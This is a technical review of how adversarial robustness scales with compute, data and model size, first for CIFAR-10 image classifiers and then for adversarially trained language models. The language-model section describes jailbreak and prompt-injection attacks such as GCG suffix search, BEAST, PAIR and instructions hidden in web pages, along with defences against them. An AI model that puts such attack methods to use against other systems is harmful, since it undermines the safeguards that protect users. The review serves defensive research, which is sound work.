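The formula of Bartoldson and colleagues held up on new runs with five times as many images as the fit had used. Both they and Debenedetti and colleagues extended their curves much further, to estimate how robust a CIFAR-10 classifier could become with far more compute than anyone has spent. Both came to pessimistic conclusions. (The two teams share an author, Bhavya Kailkhura of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.)

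### A power law from 320 models

Debenedetti and colleagues trained WideResNets of four sizes, from 36 to 266 million parameters. For each size they tried two activation functions, two losses (plain adversarial training and TRADES), five numbers of attack steps (1, 2, 5, 7 and 10), a short and a long schedule, and training with and without a million generated images. This gives 320 combinations, the same as the number of models in the study, so they evidently trained each combination once.

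A regression built from many small decision trees, fitted to 70% of the runs, closely predicted the AutoAttack accuracy of the other 30%. The inputs that helped most were whether the run used generated images, which loss it used, and how many parameters the network had. The loss and weight averaging made a large difference without generated images, but when runs used them, those choices mattered less and network size mattered more.

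The number of attack steps was not among the three inputs that most improved the predictions, although ten-step TRADES takes three times the compute of one-step TRADES. This is mild evidence for weaker attacks, but the paper doesn't report how much accuracy is lost with fewer steps. In the grid, all the 400-epoch runs used weight averaging and none of the 100-epoch runs did, so the results can't separate the effect of averaging from the effect of longer training.

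For the relation between compute and robustness, the team divided its range of FLOPs into 19 bins, kept the most robust model in each bin and fitted a power law:

accuracy = 50.86 × FLOPs^0.01

The fit explains 76% of the variation. (FLOPs here must mean billions or trillions of operations. Counted singly, the largest run would come out at about 80%, and the best model reached only 60.14%. The unit doesn't affect the ratios below.)

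With an exponent of 0.01, doubling the compute adds about 0.4 points at 60% accuracy. Going from 60.14% to 71% would take

(71 / 60.14)^(1/0.01) = 1.1806^100 ≈ 16 million

times the compute. But the published exponent has only one significant digit, and the calculation raises a number to the power of its inverse. Any exponent from 0.005 to 0.015 would round to 0.01.

| True exponent | Points per doubling of compute | Compute needed to go from 60.14% to 71% |
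|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.2 | 260 trillion times |
| 0.010 | 0.4 | 16 million times |
| 0.015 | 0.6 | 64,000 times |

So rounding alone leaves an uncertainty of nearly ten orders of magnitude. Every row supports the team's point that its recipe gains little from more compute, but none of the specific multiples is reliable. The paper also contrasts the 0.01 exponent with one of 0.95 for electricity use and carbon emissions, but this adds little because electricity use rises almost in proportion to compute for any kind of training.

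### Why the prediction failed

Peng and colleagues had already reached 71% when the paper came out, with far less than 16 million times the compute. The largest configuration in the grid, a WideResNet-70-16 trained for 400 epochs with ten-step TRADES, used about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs by the 27-pass count and reached 59.92%. Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-82-8 reached 71.59% with five times that compute, and Wu and colleagues' ViT-B/2 reached 71.3% with about three times.

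The main reason is that the power law holds data quality constant. Every run with generated images used the same million, which Gowal and colleagues had released in 2021. Wang and colleagues also used a million generated images and 400 epochs, but their images came from a newer generator, and a WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.4%. That is 3.5 points above the grid's WideResNet-70-16, with less than a seventh of the compute. Better images moved the whole curve upwards, which a curve fitted to one set of images can't predict. A fixed set of a million images also limits how much a longer run or a larger network can gain. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed part of this, as models trained with generated images scaled much better in their data than models trained without them.

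The second reason is that the recipe underperformed. One combination in the grid copied a set-up with which Gowal and colleagues had reported 63.58% on the WideResNet-70-16, but the new run reached only 59.92%. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote the training code from scratch, followed the papers and the released code, and checked their settings repeatedly, but never found the cause. They concluded that such methods may be brittle, meaning that small changes in the set-up can make them perform much worse.

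By their power law, making up those 3.7 points would take about 380 times the compute. An unexplained difference between two implementations therefore has a larger effect than the hundredfold range of compute in the grid. It may also have flattened the curve, if whatever was missing matters more for large networks. On RobustBench, the WideResNet-28-10 and WideResNet-70-16 that Rebuffi and colleagues trained with a million generated images score 60.73% and 64.20%. That is 1.2 points per doubling of compute, three times the slope of the power law.

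### The ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues avoided the first problem by including image quality in their formula. They also included an irreducible loss, so the predicted accuracy levels off instead of passing 100%, as the power law does if extended far enough. They estimate the plateau at about 90%.

That figure takes two steps. With an infinitely large network, infinitely many images and an FID of zero, the formula leaves only the irreducible loss E = 0.48. The regression line that converts loss to accuracy then gives

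1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48 = 0.898

Each 0.01 of error in E moves the ceiling by 0.75 points, and E depends on the formula used for the fit. The bottleneck formula, in which extra images from an imperfect generator can help only up to a limit, has E = 0.52. The next table applies the same line to both formulas, for perfect images and for the best images the team had.

| Formula | Images | Loss that remains | Ceiling |
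|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | Perfect (FID 0) | 0.48 | 90% |
| Parametric, refitted with all runs | Perfect (FID 0) | 0.49 | 89% |
| Bottleneck | Perfect (FID 0) | 0.52 | 87% |
| Parametric | Best available (FID 1.65) | 0.56 | 84% |
| Bottleneck | Best available (FID 1.65) | 0.63 | 79% |

The last two rows matter most for planning a real run. With today's generators and unlimited compute, robust accuracy would level off between 79% and 84%, and the best published result is already 75%. The two formulas agree closely on the runs they were fitted to, but their predicted limits differ by five points.

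The third fit has no ceiling because it only extends a straight line through the best runs. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, with images from the PFGM++ generator, the predicted loss is 0.50 (88% accuracy) for this fit, 0.61 (80%) for the parametric formula and 0.63 (79%) for the bottleneck formula.

The conversion from loss to accuracy is another weak point. By the parametric formula, the runs behind the regression line had losses between about 0.73 and 0.94, which correspond to accuracies from 71% down to 56%. The 90% ceiling corresponds to a loss of 0.48, which is about 0.25 below the lowest of those losses, while the whole range is only about 0.21 wide. The true relationship must also flatten somewhere, since the line reaches 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34 and 126% at zero. If it starts to flatten above 0.48, the ceiling is lower than 90%. The accuracies are also for 40-step PGD, so the ceiling under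 AutoAttack would be about one percentage point lower.

### The estimate of 10³⁰ FLOPs

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that reaching human performance on this benchmark would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, even with unlimited perfect images. That is around 700 million times the compute of their best run, and they estimate it would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

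Estimated human performance is 90.46%, slightly above the formula's ceiling, so the formula's predictions never quite reach it. With 10³⁰ FLOPs and an FID of zero, the best split is a network of 2.8 trillion parameters trained on 45 trillion images, each 32 pixels wide. The predicted accuracy is 88.7%, about a point below the ceiling. The reducible loss shrinks so slowly that halving the distance to the ceiling takes about 365 times the compute. The compute needed to match human performance therefore depends almost entirely on how small a gap counts as a match.

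| Distance below the ceiling | Accuracy | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 84.8% | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 points | 87.8% | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 1 point | 88.8% | 1.5 × 10³⁰ |
| Half a point | 89.3% | 6 × 10³² |

The bottleneck formula levels off at 87%, so it can't reach the values in the last three rows with any amount of compute. The figure barely depends on which runs were used in the parametric fit, though. With the coefficients from all the runs, the ceiling is slightly lower, and getting within one percentage point of it takes about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOPs.

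The estimate assumes that nobody improves the training recipe, and the same kind of assumption made the power law fail. Other authors often leave out this condition when they repeat the number. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 tutorial on certifiably robust networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues write that closing the gap to the plateau would take on the order of 10³⁰ FLOPs, without mentioning that the figure applies to one training recipe. Bartoldson and colleagues themselves concluded that progress needs better algorithms and architectures more than scale.

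### What people see in the attacked images

A plateau below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong, or that nobody could classify some of the attacked images. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to label the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack, and to mark their confidence in each label as low or high. The three then labelled the same images without the attack. GPT-4 served as a fourth rater for the attacked images.

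On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, 25% below their accuracy on the unaltered versions. GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. If people were also right on all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%.

The team then counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else, and most raters made the same wrong choice as the network. The rest were too unclear to label. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%.

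The work adds to older evidence that a perturbation within the limit can change what an image shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), people judged images that had been perturbed to change their true label. Models that were more robust in the usual sense tended to agree with these people less often, because they kept giving the old label. The CIFAR-10 benchmark also rewards giving the old label when an attacked image no longer shows what that label says, so a very high score might mean that a model is making this mistake.

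The human study is too small and too loosely controlled to support a precise limit:

- All three raters belonged to the research group, and they had no special training for the task.
- Nobody showed them the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly. Each 1% of mistakes on those would lower the 90.46% by 0.7 points.
- The attack targeted the network. An attack aimed at people might fool them more often, as the paper acknowledges.
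- The network is 93.68% accurate on unaltered images, so it got about 630 of the 2,629 wrong before any attack. AutoAttack's standard code leaves such images unchanged, so some of the raters' mistakes may have nothing to do with an attack.

The human estimate comes from three people and one network's failures, and the formula's 90% is an extrapolation that moves to 87% with a different formula, so their close match is weaker confirmation than it looks. The match also doesn't show that 90% is a hard limit for networks, because a network could still classify an invalid image correctly by picking up traces of the original that people don't notice. Robust classification is strictly impossible only where the same picture lies within the perturbation limit of two images with different labels, and the raters' answers don't measure how often that happens.

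Invalid images may also affect how much a strong training attack helps. Bartoldson and colleagues show a training picture of a horse that looks partly like a dog after the usual ten PGD steps, and the network would still learn to call it a horse. If stronger attacks produce more such pictures, some of the compute used for extra steps teaches the network wrong labels. The paper gives only one example, and nobody seems to have measured how the share of invalid training images changes with the number of steps.

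### Runs left out of the fit

The parametric formula was fitted without small networks trained on large, good datasets, which is where people would want to use it. Bartoldson and colleagues dropped every run that combined a network of fewer than 100 million parameters with more than 10 million images and an FID below 10. That removed 52 of the 232 runs in the grid, and 12 of the 40 on the best images. They dropped these runs because small networks underfit such datasets. The loss of their smallest network stopped falling as fast as the formula predicts.

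They describe the dropped runs as having far too much data for the size of the network, which is rare in current work. But the formula's predicted optimum falls in the same region. With the best images, it has fewer than 100 million parameters and more than 10 million examples at every budget from about 3 × 10¹⁷ to 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. That range includes the modest run from the first section, for which the formula gives 11 million parameters and 32 million examples, and the record budget of Wang and colleagues.

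The team found that including the dropped runs barely changes the coefficients. E goes from 0.48 to 0.49, α from 0.24 to 0.25, and β stays at 0.23. The recommended network also hardly moves, from 93 to 88 million parameters at the earlier record's budget and by even less at the modest one. The coefficients therefore don't depend much on the choice of runs, but this doesn't show that the formula is right for small networks. The formula adds one term for network size to another for data, so no refit can make it capture that a small network benefits less from extra data than a large one does.

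In new runs, the WideResNet-82-8, with 79 million parameters and about 340 million examples, lies well inside the omitted region and did slightly better than the formula predicts. The WideResNet-28-10, with 36 million parameters, did worse. With 120 million examples, Wang and colleagues measured 67.3% under AutoAttack, while the formula gives 67.9%. The three larger networks in the earlier comparison all scored 0.1 to 0.4 points above its predictions. The formula therefore probably overestimates networks below roughly 50 million parameters, and someone with a small budget should choose a somewhat larger network and fewer examples than it gives.

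### Things that neither study varied

No study has fitted attack steps and image quality together. Debenedetti and colleagues varied the steps but used one set of images, and Bartoldson and colleagues varied the images but always used ten steps. The ceiling and the 10³⁰ estimate therefore apply only to ten-step training. A weaker attack would reduce the compute per example by a factor of up to three, which is a small change to an estimate of 10³⁰, but it could also change the irreducible loss and therefore the ceiling.

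Both grids also contain only WideResNets. The ViT-L/2 of Wu and colleagues beat what the formula predicts for a WideResNet with the same compute. It also beat the best WideResNets on the leaderboard, by 44.1% to 42.7% on CIFAR-100 and by 86.1% to 85.0% on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.5 on the Euclidean size of the change. Nobody has trained a grid of transformers on CIFAR-10, so their ceiling is unknown.

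Training signals other than more images can also raise the curve. Huang and colleagues added diffusion features to the loss and gained about half a point or more for 4% more training time. Their analysis suggests that generated images lead the classifier to represent its inputs in fewer dimensions, while the features lead it to use its available dimensions to encode robust information. If that is right, the gain would not disappear as the dataset grows, although it did shrink in their experiments.

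Both curves were fitted to CIFAR-10 results. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend testing theirs with transformers on ImageNet, where the largest runs so far have gained far more per doubling than the CIFAR-10 formula gives.

### Leaderboard scores that later fell

A fitted curve is only as reliable as the accuracies used to fit it, and some published accuracies have dropped under stronger attacks. RobustBench lists both the AutoAttack score and the lowest score that any known attack has produced. Among the top 20 networks on each of its CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lists, the gap between the two scores is largest for methods that add something to a network someone else had already trained.

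| Added method | Dataset | Original network | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on Peng and colleagues' network | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable Neural ODE on a WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on Wang and colleagues' network | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

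In all four cases, the corrected score is below that of the original network. The apparent gains came from gradients that were harder for AutoAttack to follow. MeanSparse removes small variations in a network's features, and an attack can get past it by computing the gradient through a smooth approximation of that step. Adding attack images made against the original network was enough to get past the Stable Neural ODE.

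An uncorrected score can badly distort the estimated value of compute. MeanSparse seemed to add 1.6 points to the WideResNet-94-16, a gain that would take about four times the training compute under the CIFAR-10 formula. The true change was a loss of 0.6 points.

The scores of networks that rely only on adversarial training have held up much better. The WideResNet-94-16's score of 73.71% still stands, and a newer attack called MALT lowered two of Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 scores by just 0.01 and 0.06 points. All the networks in the two grids rely only on adversarial training, so later corrections are unlikely to change the fitted curves much.

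### A similar pattern in certified robustness

Networks with provable robustness offer an independent check on how robustness grows with data, whereas AutoAttack can only show that certain attacks fail. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, used networks whose output changes by no more than the Euclidean size of the change to the input. If the score of the correct class leads every other score by more than √2 × ε, no perturbation of size ε can alter the prediction. The certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that meet this condition. They used ε = 36/255 for the whole image, which is about a twelfth of the Euclidean size of a change of 8/255 to every pixel.

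The experiments used subsets of CIFAR-10 with equal compute, so a run on half the images had twice as many epochs. Each doubling of the number of images added about 5 points of certified accuracy. Raising the compute without adding data helped much less, and the benefit faded as compute increased. This matches adversarial training, where extra epochs on the 50,000 real images soon stop helping but new images keep helping.

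Accuracy can't keep rising by a fixed amount with each doubling of the data. Prach and Lampert found an S-shaped curve on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy stays near chance with very little data, rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of images, and then flattens. They report that the trend on CIFAR-10 continues with generated images. According to Brau and colleagues, though, generated images have added at most about 8 points to certified accuracy in the published methods. At 5 points per doubling, fewer than two doublings would give that gain, yet generated sets are usually many times the size of CIFAR-10. Brau and colleagues conclude that data probably can't be scaled indefinitely.

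The power law in the CIFAR-10 formula behaves similarly. Its data term implies a gain of about 7 points per doubling at 50,000 images and just under 1 point at 287 million. This result and the earlier one can't be compared directly, because one is for certified accuracy under a small Euclidean limit and the other is for accuracy under PGD. Still, in both cases a fit to small datasets would greatly overstate the value of more data.

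Prach and Lampert also constructed a problem that shows how bad the need for data can get. Each input is a list of d numbers. The first d − 1 are +1 or −1 at random, and the label is some arbitrary function of them. The last number is the label multiplied by a tiny δ. An ordinary classifier only has to read the sign of the last number, so it is always right. An attacker who can change the input by δ sets that number to zero, and a robust classifier has to work out the label from the others. There are 2^(d−1) possible combinations with unrelated labels, so a classifier that has seen n of them can only guess on the rest. Its error under attack is at least

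½ × (1 − n / 2^(d−1))

A robust classifier exists, but the number of examples needed to learn it grows exponentially with d. In the earlier toy problem of Schmidt and colleagues, that number grew only with the square root of d.

Real images have some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy on what remained. An ordinary classifier can use such faint patterns, but a small perturbation can erase them, so a robust classifier has to learn from stronger, less informative ones. Their robust networks could fit the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly, even with guarantees against much larger perturbations, so network size was not what limited them. They expect larger networks to help once there is far more data.

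## Model size and adversarial training rounds in language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. Developers also train language models on attacked inputs, but the attack and the starting point differ, so the best way to split the compute may differ too.

### How adversarial training works on text

An image attack can change every pixel by a tiny amount, so it can follow the gradient. Text is made of tokens (words or pieces of words), and there is nothing halfway between two tokens, so a text attack has to search through possible tokens. The usual method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which appends a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to the prompt. In each iteration, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for single tokens, runs the model on a batch of candidates and keeps the best one. There is no perturbation limit ε, so the attacker can pick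 any tokens, and only the length of the suffix is fixed.

With 128 candidates, one iteration takes about 130 forward passes, compared with 2 for a PGD step on an image.

The image classifiers mostly started from random weights and were trained against a new attack every time an image came up. A language model is first pre-trained on a large amount of text, then adversarially trained in rounds. In each round, the developer attacks a small set of examples, adds the attacked versions to a pool and trains on a mixture of attacked and clean text. Later rounds can reuse the examples in the pool without searching for new attacks on them.

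### Fewer rounds but more compute

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested how adversarial training works across model sizes in two families of open models. Pythia has ten sizes, all pre-trained on the same 300 billion tokens, and Qwen2.5 is a newer and stronger family. They replaced each model's output layer with a classifier and fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples. The Pythia classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters.

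The six tasks each had two possible answers. Two were standard (detecting spam and classifying the sentiment of IMDB film reviews). Two involved comparing a pair of chatbot conversations, one task for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. The last two were PasswordMatch, checking whether two passwords were the same, and WordLength, picking the longer of two words.

They used three attacks:

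- RandomToken tries suffixes of ten random tokens until one works or the budget runs out;
- GCG searches for a ten-token suffix;
- BEAST builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time, keeping the seven best candidates at each step.

They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified examples that the attack makes the model get wrong, so lower is better.

Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on WordLength, size made no difference. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for Qwen2.5 chat models. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters gave strong protection against GCG but left the models nearly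 as vulnerable to JailBroken, an attack that needs little compute.

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples with GCG and then trained for one epoch on 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean data. The attack grew from 8 iterations to 64 over the run. Even at 8 iterations, the search takes about 200 × 8 × 130 = 208,000 passes, while the training takes about 3,000. The attack therefore uses about 99% of the compute in a round, compared with 78% for ten-step TRADES on images. Reusing computation for the unchanged part of the prompt can lower the true share somewhat.

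On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer training examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more FLOPs because each pass takes more compute. Howe and colleagues therefore call them more sample-efficient but less compute-efficient. Larger models that started out more robust stayed more robust, but adversarial training didn't widen the gap.

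Larger models generalised better to one change in the attack. When GCG inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, the large models kept most of their robustness, while the small ones improved slowly or levelled off. No size reliably withstood tokens inserted at the start.

### How the compute grows with model size

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) uses data released by Howe and colleagues to estimate how quickly the compute grows. Canale registered the analysis plan, which covers eight Pythia sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, before looking at any outcomes. For each run, Canale added up the FLOPs spent on training and on the attack search until GCG's success rate fell to 10% or less. The rate also had to stay there at the next checkpoint, and accuracy on clean text had to stay within two points of its starting value. The test attack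 used 128 iterations, twice as many as the strongest training attack.

Canale then fitted

compute = a × N^α

The Pythia models all trained on the same number of tokens, so their pre-training compute is proportional to N. If α is 1, adversarial training compute is the same fraction of pre-training compute at every model size. If α is below 1, that fraction shrinks as models grow. The next table gives the results for GCG training. The adjusted interval is wider because it accounts for the study's eight analyses.

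| Task | Sizes | α | 95% interval | Adjusted interval | Compute for a model 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (main task) | 8 | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.30 to 0.89 | 4.0× |
| IMDB | 7 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | −0.02 to 0.68 | 2.2× |
| PasswordMatch | 8 | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.62 | 2.5× |
| WordLength | 7 | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 0.03 to 0.93 | 3.1× |

Canale counted scaling as helpful if the whole adjusted interval was below 0.9. The first three tasks met this criterion, and WordLength narrowly missed it. On spam detection, the compute needed as a share of pre-training compute fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The largest model needed about 33 times as many FLOPs as the smallest, but only about a twelfth as many training examples.

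The spam estimate changed little when Canale varied the analysis. The exponent was 0.58 with a 5% target and 0.47 with a 20% target, and leaving out one model size at a time gave exponents from 0.55 to 0.66.

The main weakness is that the training recipe changed with model size. To keep compute similar across models, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest for 60 rounds and the largest for 5. The attack therefore strengthened more slowly for small models, which may have made them use more compute than they needed and lowered the exponent. The four smallest sizes shared one recipe and give an exponent of 0.25, but the interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to settle the question. Weak evidence (p = 0.06) also suggests that the exponent rises with size, so these estimates may be too low for models with tens of billions of parameters.

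### Why image classifiers give a different answer

On CIFAR-10, the best network size grows with the compute budget, while on these text tasks the smallest model reaches the target with the least compute. Much of the difference comes from how hard the target is. The smallest Pythia model classified 98% of clean spam examples correctly, against 99% for the largest, and models of every size reached the robustness target, so extra parameters mostly added compute to each pass. On CIFAR-10, small networks stop improving well below the best results, however much extra data they train on.

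The CIFAR-10 formula gives much the same pattern when a small network can reach the target. The largest Pythia model in Canale's analysis is about 342 times the size of the smallest. By the formula, a network 342 times the optimal size would reach the same loss with about 11 times fewer examples and 32 times the compute, close to the factors of 12 and 33 for spam detection. The match is probably partly luck, because nobody knows whether the smallest model's 7.6 million parameters is the optimal size for spam detection. But the comparison shows that one would expect any model larger than the task requires to need fewer examples and more compute.

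An image classifier trained from scratch has to learn both to recognise objects and to resist attacks within the same compute budget. The language models in these studies were already pre-trained, so the FLOPs cover only adversarial training. Including pre-training would make the large models look even less efficient, since adversarial training used at most about 0.3% as much compute.

Developers usually choose a language model's size for its abilities, before adversarial training starts. They then have to choose the number of rounds, the strength of the attack and the number of attacked examples. Since the attack takes nearly all the compute in a round, weakening it could save far more compute than it does on images.

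### Weaker attacks on text

Training against a weak attack can fail to reach the target at any model size, though. Howe and colleagues also trained models against RandomToken and tested them with GCG. GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained less. In Canale's analysis, no model trained this way reached the 10% target on any of the four tasks. The lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%, so Canale couldn't estimate an exponent.

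RandomToken, the weaker attack, didn't save much compute. Each attack could try 1,024 to 2,048 suffixes, at one pass each, while GCG used about 1,000 passes per example at the start of training and 8,300 at the end. The smallest models also got up to 250 rounds of RandomToken training, compared with 60 of GCG.

On ImageNet, one attack step in pre-training worked as well as three. But one-step PGD is a shortened version of the test attack and follows the same gradient. RandomToken uses no gradient, so training on it is more like training an image classifier on random noise. The RandomToken result is therefore evidence against replacing the attack with a cruder one, but not against running fewer iterations of the same attack. The GCG results support running fewer iterations, since models trained on at most 64 withstood attacks of 128.

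Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, weakened GCG in another way, by shortening the suffix. They proved for a simplified transformer that a bound on its error under attack depends on

√(suffix length in testing) / (suffix length in training)

so the training suffix only has to grow with the square root of the test suffix. They then trained five chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, using GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. Training on 20 tokens cut the success of suffix attacks up to 120 tokens long by at least 30% in every experiment. For the model Vicuna-7B, it took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50 tokens.

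Training on longer suffixes did not help against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-7B was 84% without adversarial training, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes and 55% after training on 50-token suffixes. This suggests that, beyond a certain point, spending more compute on one kind of attack may not improve robustness to another.

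In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) saved much more compute by avoiding the token search. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an attack can change those numbers gradually, as PGD changes pixels. Ten steps take 10 forward and 10 backward passes per example. R2D2, an earlier method based on GCG, takes 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes, about 128 times as many in total. The measured times differ by a similar factor, at about 0.05 seconds per training example against 6.1 for R2D2.

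The robustness carried over to text attacks. On the chat model Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded on 10% of 40 harmful requests after embedding training and on 40% after R2D2. A one-step version gave about the same robustness with slightly worse performance on ordinary tasks. The same fine-tuning without an attack gave no robustness. The embedding attack takes little compute but is not really weak, because it can reach inputs that no text corresponds to.

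Training on a stronger text attack still helps against some threats. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, trained on simple injections from a fixed template, and attacks that adapt to the model broke it more than 95% of the time. *SecPO* instead trained on the strongest injections found in a search of up to 240 attempts, which cut the success rates of three adaptive attacks by factors of 1.5 to 14.5.

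Other developers can train on the released injections without running the search themselves. Attacks on a text model can therefore be computed once and reused, like a set of generated images, if they still work against the next model.

The variety of the training text matters too. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that models trained against optimised attacks still fail when someone translates a harmful request or puts it in the past tense. They used a diffusion language model to write 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 most effective, and applied the embedding attack to them. After the same number of weight updates, the resulting models were substantially more robust than models trained on fixed datasets. The comparison leaves out the compute used to write and test the prompts.
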